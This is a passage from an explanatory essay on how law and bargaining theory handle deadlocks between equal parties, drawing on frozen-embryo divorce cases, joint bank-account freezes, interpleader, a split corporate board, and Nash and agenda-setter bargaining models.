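The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for this bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Someone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce something should explain why the present amount is best. If they cannot, one may suspect that they merely favour what exists. Suppose Marta wants to raise the cottage's rent from £600 a week to £700, and Ines objects that this would lose money. If Ines also thinks that £500 would lose money, she needs a reason for believing £600 is about right. She may well have one, for example if the sisters tried several prices in earlier years. Bostrom and Ord accept that the cost and risk of changing can also be good reasons for staying put.

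Their test can also be applied to the no-change rule itself, although it is meant for beliefs about what is best, and a defender can say that the rule doesn't depend on any such belief. If clinics thawed a couple's embryos on the day of their divorce unless both signed a form to keep them, few people who now defend continued storage as "leaving things as they are" would defend thawing on the same ground. Presumably they favor storage because thawing can't be undone. Their argument therefore rests mainly on reversibility, which, unlike neutrality, depends on facts that a court can check.

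### When holding costs less than acting

The case for waiting comes down to comparing two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed act is right. Let *H* be the cost of wrongly holding, meaning the loss if the parties wait when they should have acted. Let *A* be the cost of wrongly acting. Someone who waits makes a mistake with probability *p*, and someone who acts makes one with probability 1 − *p*. So waiting is better when

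*p* · *H* < (1 − *p*) · *A*

which is the same as saying that *p* is smaller than *A* / (*A* + *H*). If the two costs are equal, one should act only when the act is more likely right than wrong. As *A* grows relative to *H*, one needs to be surer before acting.

The American judge Richard Posner used nearly the same inequality for interim injunctions in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). The inequality is a rougher version of the comparison Bray asks judges to make. A dissenting judge objected that judges cannot put reliable numbers into such a formula. This is usually true, but they can often tell which harm is much larger and use the formula to see what follows from that.

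Suppose Marta wants to fell an old oak at the cottage because she thinks it is diseased and may fall on the shed. She also wants to replace some roof tiles before winter because she thinks the roof will leak. Ines objects to both.

| | Felling the oak | Repairing the roof |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of wrongly holding, *H* | £3,000 (a crushed shed) | £9,000 (ruined ceilings) |
| Cost of wrongly acting, *A* | £12,000 (a healthy tree lost) | £600 (an unnecessary repair) |
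| Expected loss from waiting, if *p* = 1/2 | £1,500 | £4,500 |
| Expected loss from acting, if *p* = 1/2 | £6,000 | £300 |
| How sure one must be before acting | more than 80% | more than about 6% |

A judge who knows only that two equals disagree has no reason to think either is more likely to be right, so *p* = 1/2 is a sensible starting point. The probabilities then cancel, and waiting is better whenever *H* is smaller than *A*. Used this way, the no-change rule is a rule of thumb based on the belief that wrongly acting usually does more harm than wrongly waiting. That is true of the oak but badly wrong for the roof. People with equal power may also not be equally reliable, so if Marta is a tree surgeon, a judge may reasonably put *p* above 1/2 for the oak.

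The cost of waiting also usually grows with time. If each further year of wrongly leaving the oak adds £1,500 to the damage, then at *p* = 1/2 the two costs are equal after six years. So an order to wait can be right when a court makes it and become wrong later, even if nobody has learned anything new about the tree.

### Seventeen embryos

Frozen embryos seem to be the best case for waiting, because a freezer keeps them in the same state, while the two main alternatives, birth and destruction, are permanent. The leading American decision for the no-change rule is *In Re the Marriage of Witten* (2003), written by Justice Ternus for the Supreme Court of Iowa.

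Trip and Tamera Witten had been married for about seven and a half years when Trip asked for a divorce in April 2002. Tamera could not conceive naturally, and several attempts at in vitro fertilisation (IVF) had failed. A medical centre in Nebraska still stored seventeen of their embryos. Their contract, which had a clause about death but did not provide for divorce, allowed the centre to release the embryos only with the signed approval of both.

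Tamera and Trip could not agree on any way to end the embryos' storage. Tamera wanted to use them to have a child, which Trip refused, and she rejected his offer to donate them to another couple. Neither wanted to destroy them. The trial judge enforced the contract and barred both from using or moving the embryos without the other's written consent.

Tamera appealed, asking the court to treat the embryos like children and award custody according to their best interests. Ternus rejected this because custody law decides how parents share a child, whereas the Wittens were disputing whether to become parents. Tamera also argued that Trip had agreed to have children by taking part in IVF and could not back out. Ternus found no Iowa law that obliged Trip to go through with having children, and held that the partners had equal authority over the embryos.

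The justices upheld the trial judge's order, but for a different reason. They refused to hold either spouse to an earlier agreement about the embryos once that spouse had changed their mind. Iowa law already allowed for changes of mind in family matters. Parents had to wait 72 hours after a birth before giving up their rights to the child, and courts would not force anyone to keep a promise to marry. Divorce also cancelled gifts to a spouse in an earlier will.

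The court based its rule on a 1999 article by the law professor Carl Coleman. Coleman thought that people cannot reliably predict how they will feel about parenthood, and that couples who must sign a form to get treatment are not choosing freely. Ternus also cited a study of 41 couples who recorded a decision about their embryos before and after treatment, only 12 of whom made the same choice both times. Coleman proposed that nobody should use, donate or destroy an embryo without both partners' consent at the time. If they could not agree, the embryos should stay in storage, because storage is the only option that leaves room for a later agreement. Lawyers call this rule contemporaneous mutual consent. The Iowa court adopted it, so neither Trip nor Tamera could do anything with the embryos unless they reached a new agreement.

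### Who pays for waiting, and how long it lasts

The court expected the embryos to stay in storage "indefinitely" unless both spouses agreed to destroy them. It charged the storage fees to whoever opposed destruction, following Coleman's view that a person who insists on storage should be willing to pay for it. This is fair, since otherwise one party could demand an endless delay at the other's expense. But both spouses had caused the delay, because Tamera had vetoed donating the embryos and Trip had vetoed her using them. Judging by their evidence at trial, both opposed destruction and would share the fees. Trip could stop paying by dropping his opposition to destruction, and he could still veto a pregnancy. Tamera would then pay alone to preserve a chance of pregnancy that depended on his consent.

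The fees are moderate. Julia Hesse, a lawyer who represents fertility clinics, said in a Harvard discussion that long-term storage costs $500 to $1,000 a year (Sweet, 2026, *You're getting a divorce. What happens to the frozen embryo?*). That is $5,000 to $10,000 over ten years.

The length of storage is a bigger difficulty for the court's reasoning. The Wittens' contract ended the medical centre's duty to store the embryos after ten years, or earlier if nobody paid, and the court said in a footnote that it did not mean to extend this period. So although the order forbade any disposal without both spouses' signatures, the storage contract would expire even if neither signed. A lapse favours Trip. If the spouses never agree and the centre does not renew, he will not become a father, and Tamera will lose her chance without any judge deciding that she should.

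In the hold-or-act test, the harm from wrongly waiting starts small, because Tamera could still use the embryos next year. It grows as she gets older, and she loses the chance entirely when storage ends or she can no longer arrange a pregnancy. The harm from wrongly acting is unwanted parenthood, which is large from the start and does not shrink. Waiting is clearly right for a few months while a couple try to reach an agreement, but the court made it the final order in a divorce.

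One can still defend the order by arguing that unwanted parenthood is always worse than losing the chance to have a genetic child. Many American judges have said something close to this, and Ternus noted that the objector would usually win under the other approaches too. But anyone who argues this way is ranking the spouses' interests, and no longer needs the claim that storage keeps both outcomes open.

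The choice of baseline matters here too. Tamera argued that Trip had already agreed to have children, which treats the couple's shared plan as the status quo and makes Trip the one who wants a change. Like Barry's travellers, the Wittens had nothing to show which of them was asking for something new.

British law instead made destruction the fallback. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 required both partners' consent for storage as well as use, so embryos were destroyed if either partner withdrew. Natallie Evans challenged this after her former partner withdrew his consent. Treatment for ovarian cancer had left their six stored embryos as her only chance of a genetic child. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against her in 2007 by thirteen votes to four. Parliament later allowed storage to continue for up to a year after a withdrawal, to give couples time to reconsider.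 This no-change rule with a time limit fits Coleman's reasons for waiting better than an open-ended order does.

An Indian court has also required consent to last until use. On 2 December 2026 the Karnataka High Court refused to order a clinic to treat a 41-year-old woman with her estranged husband's frozen sperm after he withdrew his consent (Plumber, 2026, *Karnataka High Court Rejects Woman's Plea To Use Estranged Husband's Frozen Sperm*). However, sperm comes from one person, so the case offers little guidance on power that two people share.

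### Holding couples to what they signed

Most American courts that have faced the problem look first for an agreement between the partners. The main authority is *Kass v. Kass*, which New York's highest court decided in 1998. A couple had agreed that their clinic should use any remaining embryos for research if the couple could not decide what to do with them. After the divorce, the wife wanted the embryos for what she called her only chance of genetic motherhood. The court held her to the agreement, reasoning that couples should decide these matters themselves, before they quarrel, and that an advance agreement would serve little purpose if it bound them only while they still agreed.

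The contract approach accepts that a joint power needs joint consent, but it differs from the Iowa rule over when that consent counts. Its great advantage is that it can settle the dispute with an answer both partners once chose, and neither can gain by refusing to sign something new. Its weakness is that couples usually sign a clinic's standard form at the start of treatment, and the form may be badly written.

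Three recent cases involved forms with nearly identical wording. In each, the couple had ticked a box agreeing that, if they divorced, a court decree or settlement would direct the clinic either to use the embryos for a pregnancy "in one of us" or to donate them to another couple.

In *E.L. v A.S.* (Capitti, 2025), a New York judge found a couple's form clear enough to enforce. The couple had two embryos after five rounds of egg retrieval, and the wife said she could produce no more healthy eggs. In March 2024 the husband emailed the clinic to withdraw his consent and insist that "the status quo must remain", but in court he asked for an order to destroy the embryos. The judge awarded both to the wife. The couple had rejected destruction and research on the form, and neither was asking for donation, so the only option left was to use the embryos for a pregnancy. The husband relied on a line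 in small print about withdrawing from the programme. The judge answered that a clause about divorce would be pointless if either spouse could cancel it by divorcing.

In *E.B. v. R.N.*, an Ohio appeal court found almost the same wording confusing. The trial judge had awarded seven embryos to each spouse, on condition that both donate them all to another couple. Judge Carr (2024) pointed out that the box on the form contained several options and did not say which applied. The court put the form aside and gave all fourteen embryos to the wife.

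According to Colorado Lawyer's *Elken v. Bain*, a Colorado trial judge faced with the same choice between pregnancy and donation weighed the partners' interests instead. The Colorado Court of Appeals approved this method even though the couple had never married.

Kirschbaum (2019) had already complained that couples face uncertainty about their embryos "even when they sign contracts", and these cases support that complaint. They also weaken the argument that advance agreements let couples keep the decision out of court, since all three couples had agreed, in effect, to let a court decide if they could not.

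### Weighing one loss against the other

If a couple has no usable agreement, most courts compare the partners' interests. The Tennessee Supreme Court introduced this approach in *Davis v. Davis* (1992), where the former wife wanted to donate the embryos and the former husband wanted to discard them. The court held that the partner who wants to avoid parenthood should ordinarily win, but that the case would be closer if the other had no reasonable way to become a parent. In *J.B. v. M.B.* (2001), the New Jersey Supreme Court reasoned that refusing the husband the embryos did not end his chance of becoming a father, because he could still have children with somebody else, while giving them to him could have made his former wife a parent permanently and against her will.

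Here the hold-or-act test weighs the effects on each spouse's life, and it can favour acting. In *Reber v. Reiss* (Strassburger, 2012), a Pennsylvania woman learned at 36 that she had breast cancer. She put off treatment so that she and her husband could create thirteen embryos, then had surgery, chemotherapy and radiation. Her husband left and had a son with another woman. By then 44 and childless, she asked for the embryos. The appeal court agreed that they were probably her only chance of a genetic child, and that this outweighed her husband's wish not to have one with her.

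The husband in that case also argued that the embryos should no longer exist because the clinic's form limited storage to three years. Strassburger answered that the limit was part of the couple's agreement with the clinic and settled nothing between the spouses, who in any case had never received the required notice of destruction. This is a better treatment of an expiry date than Iowa's, because the court did not let the clinic's timetable decide which spouse won.

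Courts have since given trial judges lists of factors to weigh. The Indiana Lawyer's *On issue of 1st impression, COA lays out test* reports one from an Indiana appeal court, which sided with a mother who wanted a second child over a father who wanted to discard the couple's last embryo. The court told judges to consider what the party who wants to preserve the embryos intends to do with them, whether that person could have children in another way, why the couple began IVF, how heavy a burden parenthood would be for the other party, and whether either is using the embryos as leverage in the divorce.

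Ternus had attacked this method as inconsistent. If judges won't enforce a couple's own earlier agreement because the matter is too personal, she reasoned, they have even less business making the decision for the couple. The Ohio case shows the danger of letting judges decide. The majority relied partly on a state policy of preferring childbirth to abortion, and it treated the husband's choice as already made when he helped to create the embryos, though a man in his position might have thought he could still decide later.

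The Ohio judges would normally have sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider, but they declined, explaining that the wife's chances of pregnancy were falling as she got older and more delay would harm her. The Iowa judges did not discuss this harm in their opinion.

### The objection that nobody will agree

The Pennsylvania judges rejected the Iowa rule in a footnote, calling it "totally unrealistic" and adding, "If the parties could reach an agreement, they would not be in court."

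This criticism is a little unfair to the rule, which only settles what happens until the parties agree and does not predict that they will. People do change their minds about embryos, as the 41 couples show, though those couples were reconsidering together and were not fighting a divorce. But the footnote does weaken the argument from reversibility. Storage keeps both outcomes open only if there is a real chance that both spouses will one day sign the same form. If there is none, the court has in effect decided for the objector, only more slowly.

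The Colorado Supreme Court went further in *In re Marriage of Rooks* (2018). The couple had three children and six frozen embryos, and the wife wanted more children. Justice Márquez, writing for a 4–3 majority, told judges to look for an agreement between the spouses and, if there was none, to weigh their interests. According to a 2019 opinion of the Colorado Court of Appeals, the majority rejected mutual consent because it could leave embryos in storage for ever and would in practice give one party a veto. Courthouse News reports that Márquez also feared it would give one spouse unfair leverage over the other.

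Justice Hood, in dissent, preferred to keep the embryos frozen until the couple agreed, because he did not think judges should decide who becomes a parent. He would have made both spouses pay for storage. Sharing the cost fits a standstill better than Iowa's rule does, since each spouse is blocking something the other wants, but it does not end the standstill.

Decisions since 2024 have mostly gone against leaving embryos frozen, but they have not always favoured the same spouse. A Georgia appeal court upheld an award to a woman who could not conceive without IVF, according to To Vima's *She Saved for Years for IVF. A Divorce Jeopardized the Embryos*. The Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear a dispute over a single embryo, Michigan Public (2025) reports. This left in place a divided appeal court's 2023 decision to award the embryo to the former husband, because he had the closest biological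 connection to it and should not have to have another child with his former wife. The Texas Supreme Court also declined to hear a woman's appeal in a dispute with her former husband, who told reporters he was happy with the result, according to Texas Tribune's *Texas Supreme Court rejects case that could have imperiled IVF access* (2024).

The case that came closest to a standstill was in Virginia. When Honeyhline and Jason Heidemann divorced in 2018, they agreed to keep two embryos in storage until they or a court decided what to do with them (Bisset, *Embryos aren't property, judge says, dismissing woman's case against ex*). Honeyhline, a cancer survivor, later sued to have the embryos divided, as a co-owner of land might. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2025 because embryos are not property that a court can divide (Insurance Journal, *Judge Finds Frozen Embryos Are Not Property That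 Can Be Divided*, 2025). Roman co-owners and the Louisiana father could tolerate the other side's veto because either side could end the co-ownership. The ruling denied the Heidemanns that option, and their agreement to wait remained.

Clinics must keep storing the embryos while couples disagree. Sweet reports that the United States has more than a million frozen embryos, that people have filed more than 500 cases about embryos since 1980, and that the highest courts of nine states have dealt with such disputes without agreeing on a standard. Professional guidelines let clinics discard embryos after a long period without contact, but clinics hesitate because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity. Hesse wants a law that limits storage to ten years. This would relieve the clinics, but it would also give deadlocked couples a fallback that lets the spouse who does not want a child prevail by waiting.

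## Banks, escrow agents and companies caught between equal parties

The clinics in the embryo cases stored embryos under a contract with two people, whose instructions they could not all follow. Banks, law firms, estate agents and shipping companies are regularly in the same position. Each is a *holder*, a third party that keeps or controls something for co-equal parties. Like these clinics, most holders have no stake in who wins, but either party may sue them for obeying the other.

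### A joint account before and after a quarrel

An ordinary joint account starts out under a *mandate*, a document the customers sign to settle whose instructions the bank will follow, rather than under the no-change rule. *You and your joint account* (2022), a leaflet from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, describes two kinds of mandate. A both-to-sign mandate requires two signatures for every withdrawal. An either-to-sign mandate, the only kind some banks offer, lets one customer empty or overdraw the account without the other's knowledge, and each is then liable for the whole overdraft.

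Once one customer reports a dispute, however, the bank may insist on both signatures or stop all withdrawals. OakNorth, a British bank, may also suspend transactions if it receives conflicting instructions, until both customers clarify them, according to its page *How does a joint account work?* UK Finance says either customer can ask for a both-to-sign mandate, though not every bank will agree, while going back to either-to-sign needs the consent of both customers and the bank.

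*DRN-4633076*, a 2024 decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles British customers' complaints against banks, describes a freeze on a joint account. Mr D was separating from his wife. His lawyer told her in writing that he would move two months' salary out of their joint account at the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), and he says she did not object. On Friday 18 August 2023 he transferred £24,182 to an account in his own name at the same bank. Later that morning his wife rang RBS to report a marital dispute. RBS froze the joint account and began to reverse the transfer, and the reversal took effect on Monday. By then Mr D had spent some of the money, so his own account went overdrawn and shops declined his card.

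An adviser told the husband that direct debits from the joint account would go out as normal, but RBS staff checked each one by hand, and three went unpaid. RBS also let him think that visiting his branch would solve the problem, although only he and his wife together could lift the freeze.

The ombudsman found both the freeze and the reversal fair, because RBS had tried to restore the account to its position at the start of the day it learned of the dispute. But he also found that RBS had broken its own terms by failing to tell Mr D about the freeze straight afterwards, and RBS could give no reason for this. He thought the £200 it had already paid was enough for its mistakes, and he did not uphold the complaint.

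RBS had in effect chosen a baseline, the morning of the day it received the notice. This removes part of the reward for moving first, since a customer who empties the account at nine o'clock gains nothing if the other account holder calls at eleven that day. But the baseline goes back only to that morning, so if Mr D's wife had called a week later, the same reasoning would have left the money with him.

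Banks differ over what continues during a freeze. According to neon's *What happens in the event of a dispute?*, the Swiss banking app stops all outgoing payments, including regular ones, but still accepts incoming money. Overdraft interest generally keeps running. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5821602*, a customer of the British bank NatWest found that he had been unable to access his joint account for two weeks in March 2025. The account ran up just over £100 in interest, for which the bank held both customers liable. The ombudsman did not order a refund, but he awarded £200 because NatWest gave no evidence to justify what it had done.

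The customers usually have to agree and sign a new mandate before the bank lifts a freeze. UK Finance describes the freeze as normally a temporary step until the bank has instructions from both customers, but nothing in this procedure forces either of them to give instructions.

### What a bank risks by paying and by waiting

American state law can give a bank a reason to wait when customers who share an account disagree. Under the Maine Legislature's *§6-226. Discharge*, a bank that pays one of them according to the terms of the account is safe from later claims, even if the money belonged to the other. It loses this protection once a customer has told it in writing not to pay and it has had a reasonable time to act. It may then refuse to pay "without liability", so waiting is safer than paying.

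The hold-or-act test gives a rough figure for how sure a bank should be before it pays on one customer's word. The threshold is *A* / (*A* + *H*), where *A* is the bank's own cost of paying the wrong person and *H* is its own cost of a mistaken freeze. If *A* meant paying Mr D's £24,182 a second time and *H* were £200 in compensation, the bank should pay only if it is more than 99% sure that the customer is entitled to the money.

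British banks sometimes face smaller losses. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6311356*, decided in 2026, Mr B told Santander that his mother had separated from the man who shared her account and that he feared the man would take money from it. An adviser wrongly assured him that everyone would have to agree to any transaction. Two months later, the other side withdrew £20,000 over two days. The ombudsman thought Santander could have blocked the account when Mr B first raised the dispute. She awarded £600 but not the £20,000, because neither she nor the bank could say whose money it was.

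If wrongly paying costs £600, the bank needs to be only 75% sure. But a bank facing two angry customers is seldom that sure, so it still has reason to wait. It can also lose the whole sum by failing to act. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank had enough reason to lock funds but failed to do so* (2021) describes a New Zealand woman who told her bank that her husband had left, was on the run from the police and had emptied their joint accounts. The bank did not block a joint deposit of $12,000 that was due to mature five days later, and the husband took it. The bank agreed to repay the money, and she agreed to return it if she recovered it from him.

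Other legal systems distribute the risk differently. Under California's *Probate Code section 5405*, a bank is protected from liability for paying until it receives a court order forbidding payment. Cyprus Mail's *Banks are obliged to act on the terms agreed with clients* (2023) describes a rule nearly opposite to Maine's. A Cypriot bank must follow the mandate and ignore quarrels between its customers, and a customer it refuses to pay can sue it. Waiting is therefore the riskier choice for the bank, and whichever spouse reaches the bank first can take everything. Whether a bank prefers to wait depends on which mistake the law holds it liable for.

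### Handing the dispute to a court

A bank that waits still has the money and two people demanding it. A procedure called *interpleader* lets a holder get out of the dispute by asking a court to decide who should receive the money or property, and the rival claimants then have to argue with each other.

The American federal version, in the U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*, covers money or property worth at least $500 that people from different states claim. The holder deposits it with the court, or gives a bond for its value, and the claimants litigate over it. Under the English rules, which the Ministry of Justice publishes, this is called a stakeholder application. The holder must state that it claims nothing except its costs, that it is not colluding with any claimant, and that it will pay or transfer the money or property as the court directs. It must also notify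 every claimant it knows of, and they have 14 days to set out their grounds.

*Stephenson Harwood LLP v Medien Patentverwaltung AG* (Floyd, 2020) concerned a law firm in this position. The firm had acted for a Swiss company in a patent case that settled for $6.5 million. An American lawyer who had helped with the case claimed about $570,000 of the settlement as a success fee, and the company denied owing him anything. The firm set that sum aside when settlement money arrived in early January 2019. Both claimants then demanded it and threatened legal action, so the firm applied to the court at the end of the month. Almost two years later, the claimants were still arguing in the Court of Appeal about whether an English court could hear their dispute.

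Floyd also pointed out that, contrary to the usual description, interpleader no longer lets the holder drop out of the case. The old English rules let a court release the holder. Under the present rules, the holder takes "a back seat" while the claimants argue but remains a party, because the court will tell it what to do in the final order.

The procedure is still spreading to new kinds of holder. In March 2026 Pelling (2026), in *Kama Metal Trading LLC v Maersk A/S*, heard a shipping company's application over cargo that more than one party claimed. HFW's *Caught in the middle when carriers face rival claims for delivery* describes the case as the first in which a carrier used the procedure in such a dispute. The procedure allows the carrier to deliver as the court directs without being liable to the losing claimant.

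Interpleader suits disputes over who should receive something, but it helps much less when the parties agree that they both own it and disagree about what to do with it. A court could tell a letting agent how to divide the rent from Marta and Ines's cottage, but that would not settle whether the sisters should let the cottage.

Escrow contracts cover the same problem in advance. An *escrow agent* keeps money or documents during a sale and releases them when the agreed conditions are met. In a standard form, Chicago Title, an American title insurer, reserves the right to hold disputed funds until it receives a joint order from the parties or a court order, and to start interpleader itself. Under closing instructions used by the City of Everett, in Washington state, an agent that receives conflicting instructions must notify the parties and ask for new ones, and may deposit everything with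 a court. The parties often pay the agent's costs of going to court. Under the clause in Law Insider's *Conflicting Instructions*, an agent that hands the money to a court can recover its reasonable legal fees from them.

### A company whose board has split in half

When a board divides equally, the company is caught in the middle, along with its staff, bank account and public voice. Will (2022) decided such a case, *In re Aerojet Rocketdyne Holdings, Inc*, in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law.

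Aerojet made propulsion systems for spacecraft and weapons, and had eight directors. Its chief executive, Eileen Drake, and its executive chairman, Warren Lichtenstein, fell out over a planned sale to Lockheed Martin, and the board split evenly, with three other directors on each side. In January 2022 the board failed to agree on candidates for its next election. Steel Partners, an investment firm controlled by Lichtenstein that held about 5% of Aerojet, then nominated seven people, including Lichtenstein and his three allies.

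Drake's side answered in the company's name with a press release suggesting that Lichtenstein was trying to gain leverage over an internal investigation into his conduct. The company's outside lawyers, to whom it paid a $250,000 retainer, threatened Lichtenstein's side with legal action. On 4 February each half put a motion to the full board, and neither passed. Drake's allies wanted a committee of three of their own members to speak for Aerojet, and Lichtenstein wanted the company to declare itself neutral.

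Will first applied the ordinary rule that a company acts through its board, and the board acts by majority. Four directors out of eight are not a majority, so the press release, the hiring of the lawyers and the retainer were unauthorised, even though Drake's side sincerely believed it was entitled to act.

She then held that the company had to stay neutral while the board was deadlocked over the election, because neither half had "a greater claim to the company's name or resources". Drake's side argued that it was defending Aerojet against an attack by an activist investor. Will replied that half of the directors were on the supposed attacker's list, and that nominating candidates for an election is not an attack. It also didn't matter that the chief executive belonged to one of the halves. In *Campbell v. Loew's* (1957), the same court had refused to let a company president use his "physical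 control" of the business to make his faction its only voice.

Will banned both sides from using the company's money or name in the campaign until the shareholders had elected a new board. Will had earlier rejected a request from Drake's side for a $20 million company fund to cover campaign costs.

The motion to declare the company neutral failed, but the law imposed neutrality anyway. As with the tied vote on the blue walls, the board never chose silence, but a company has to stay silent when nobody can validly speak for it. The neutrality covered only the election. Drake continued to run Aerojet's daily business, much as Lindley's firm goes on trading while its partners quarrel, so one party was in charge of the staff that both halves of the board shared. Some executives kept helping her campaign after Will's first order, although Will declined to hold anyone in contempt.

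### Hold, tell both sides, favour neither

In all these settings, the holder must keep the disputed thing safe, tell every party what it has done, and not take a side. *Freezing an account*, guidance from New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme, which handles complaints against banks, sets out these duties almost in full. Under this guidance, a bank should check that the dispute is genuine, suspend the account, explain to all the customers why it did so and what they must do to lift the suspension, and leave them to settle the argument themselves.

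A customer who hears about a freeze in advance can withdraw the money first. The guidance therefore does not require the bank to warn anyone beforehand, but the bank must tell every customer as soon as possible afterwards and cannot rely on one of them to pass on the news.

Banks seem to neglect the duty to tell more often than the duty to hold. RBS did not tell Mr D, and NatWest's stated policy is not to inform one customer when the other blocks an account. In a New Zealand case from the Banking Ombudsman Scheme, a bank froze a partnership's accounts at one partner's request without telling the others. A year later the accounts were still frozen, and the partnership had lost possible rent because it could not renovate a property. The bank paid $5,000. Such silence also undermines neutrality, because only the partner who asked for the freeze can plan around it.

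A freeze rarely suits both parties equally, so it is hard for a bank to favour neither. In the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank failed to follow its own policy when blocking joint account* (2025), a bank mistakenly blocked a divorced couple's home-loan account without asking whether they were in dispute. The former wife then told the bank to keep the block, and the ombudsman could not compel the bank to remove it, although interest was building up and the account was near its limit. The bank treated both customers correctly from then on, but the former wife got the result she wanted. An abusive former partner can use a joint mortgage in the same way.

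### When waiting protects only the holder

Someone who holds disputed money and cannot be blamed for waiting has little reason to release it. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank froze accounts longer than justified* (2024) describes a society that suspected three of its officers of taking its money. The society removed them, and in 2017 the bank froze its accounts. In March 2022 the charities regulator recognised the society's new officers as its legitimate representatives, but the bank still refused to lift the freeze without a court order or the old officers' consent. When the ombudsman intervened, the bank gave the old officers a month to claim an interest in the money. They made no claim, and the bank restored access. It then paid $12,600 for lost interest and $7,500 for inconvenience.

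The month's notice took almost no effort and could have ended the freeze at least a year earlier. It was also consistent with the duty to favour neither side, since it gave the old officers a fair chance to object and the bank did not have to judge whether they were right.

In Florida, an estate broker who holds a deposit and receives conflicting demands for it must take steps to resolve the dispute. A statute published by the Florida Senate requires the broker to ask the state's property commission for a ruling, go to court, or, if everyone consents, use arbitration or mediation. The Florida Administrative Code's *Notice Requirements* give the broker 15 business days from the last demand to notify the commission and 30 to start one of these procedures. The deposit stays frozen in the meantime.

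British bank customers have no comparable deadline. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4730583*, Mr S shared an either-to-sign account with a relative, and the money was meant to pay for storing another relative's belongings. In April 2020 the other customer moved much of it to a personal account. Mr S reported this to Santander, which blocked further withdrawals by either of them. The terms of the account would have let him withdraw the rest himself if he had said nothing. By 2024 he had lost contact with the other customer, whose signature he needed, and was paying the storage costs himself. The ombudsman found that Santander had followed its terms and treated him fairly, so the money stayed blocked.

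## Who gains from a standstill

Santander's freeze applied to both Mr S and his relative, but it hurt Mr S more because he was paying the storage bills. If he had found his relative, he would probably have had to offer something in return for the relative's signature.

A fallback affects co-equal parties even when they eventually agree. It sets their *disagreement point*, which is what each has if bargaining fails, and the party who can live with that more comfortably can hold out for better terms.

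### Splitting the gain from agreement

In a 1950 paper, the American mathematician John Nash worked out how much better those terms should be. He set four conditions for a reasonable bargain. The parties should not pass up a deal that would make one of them better off without hurting the other. If their positions are identical, they should get the same. The result should not depend on the units each party uses to measure its benefits, and it should not change if someone removes options the parties would not have chosen anyway. Nash proved that only one rule satisfies these conditions.

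Suppose a deal is worth 100 to two sisters together. Marta receives *x* and Ines receives 100 − *x*. Their disagreement points are *a* and *b*. Under Nash's rule they choose the *x* that makes this product as large as possible:

(*x* − *a*) · (100 − *x* − *b*)

The two brackets are the sisters' gains from agreeing. They always add up to 100 − *a* − *b*, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. So each sister receives the value of her disagreement point plus half of whatever agreement adds. (This simple form assumes that each values every extra pound alike.)

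Say the sisters own a field beside the cottage in equal halves, and a buyer offers £100,000 for it. If they don't sell, Marta will keep grazing her horses there, which is worth £30,000 to her, and Ines will keep growing vegetables, which is worth £10,000 to her. Selling therefore leaves them £60,000 better off together. Split equally, that is a gain of £30,000 each, so Marta takes £60,000 of the price and Ines takes £40,000.

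Now suppose that Ines has borrowed money and needs the sale to repay it. Without a sale, the interest would leave her £20,000 worse off. The sale now adds £90,000, so each sister gains £45,000 compared with not selling. Marta takes £75,000 and Ines £25,000. Marta gets £15,000 more than before because Ines can't afford to wait, although their shares in the field, the buyer's offer and Marta's grazing are all unchanged.

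Marta can also profit by making the standstill worse. Her share rises by 50p for every pound Ines would lose without a deal, and falls by 50p for every pound she would lose herself. In the first version of the story, suppose she starts a quarrel over the fence that would cost her £10,000 and Ines £30,000 if they never sold. Their disagreement points become £20,000 and −£20,000, and the split becomes £70,000 to £30,000, so the threat gains Marta £10,000. Nash extended his theory to threats of this kind in 1953.

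A right to leave limits this power. In 1986 the economists Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky distinguished what a party receives during a dispute from what it could get by ending the relationship. What it could get by leaving matters only if that is more than the deal on offer. If Ines could have the field divided in court and get £35,000 after costs, she would refuse £25,000, and Marta would have to offer her £35,000. The Roman lawsuit for dividing common property gave weaker co-owners this protection. Such a lawsuit would not help Ines if legal fees left her with only £15,000.

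### When one side makes the only offer

In Nash's model, the sisters bargain on equal terms apart from their disagreement points. If Marta could make a single final offer, she would do even better, because Ines would accept anything slightly better than a standstill. In the first case, Marta could keep almost £90,000. In the second, she could keep the whole price and have Ines pay her nearly £20,000 to get rid of the field.

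Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied this power in local referendums. In their example, a school board or public department that wants the largest budget it can get proposes a figure, and residents can only accept it or fall back on a level of spending fixed by law, usually called the *reversion*. Suppose the deciding voter would like to spend 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending by the same amount equally. If the reversion is 80, the board can get 120 approved. If it is 40, the board can get 160. If it is 100 or more, the board can't get a larger budget approved.

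The two economists drew the odd conclusion that residents may be better off if the board can raise some tax without asking them, because a board that needs permission for all its taxes can threaten them with no schools. They also applied the model to a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. In their three-voter example, the worse the old bridge is, the more the department can persuade voters to spend on a new one. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for a new bridge that is worth building would not depend on the state of the old one.

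Oregon offered a way to test the theory. A school district there could raise a certain sum without a vote, based on its 1916 spending and growing by 6% a year. Many districts had a low starting figure or none, for reasons unrelated to their current pupils. In 1987 the state introduced a "safety net", which let a district whose proposal failed spend at least as much as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal compared the two systems in *The twilight of the setter* and found that the safety net "sharply limited" the boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the reversion.

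A school board and its voters are not equal parties, since only the board writes proposals. But the Oregon result is still useful evidence because the law changed the fallback while the boards kept their power to propose. It also gives a reason to be careful with rules that end an arrangement unless the parties renew it, because they put pressure on whichever party needs the arrangement most.

### When an agreement becomes the next fallback

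The opposite rule, under which an agreement continues until the parties change it, also has a drawback. Dziuda and Loeper (2016) modelled this rule in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, using parties whose preferences change over time. They found that such parties disagree more often than they would if the fallback were fixed from outside. Under certain conditions, parties who care enough about the future never agree, even if they want nearly the same things.

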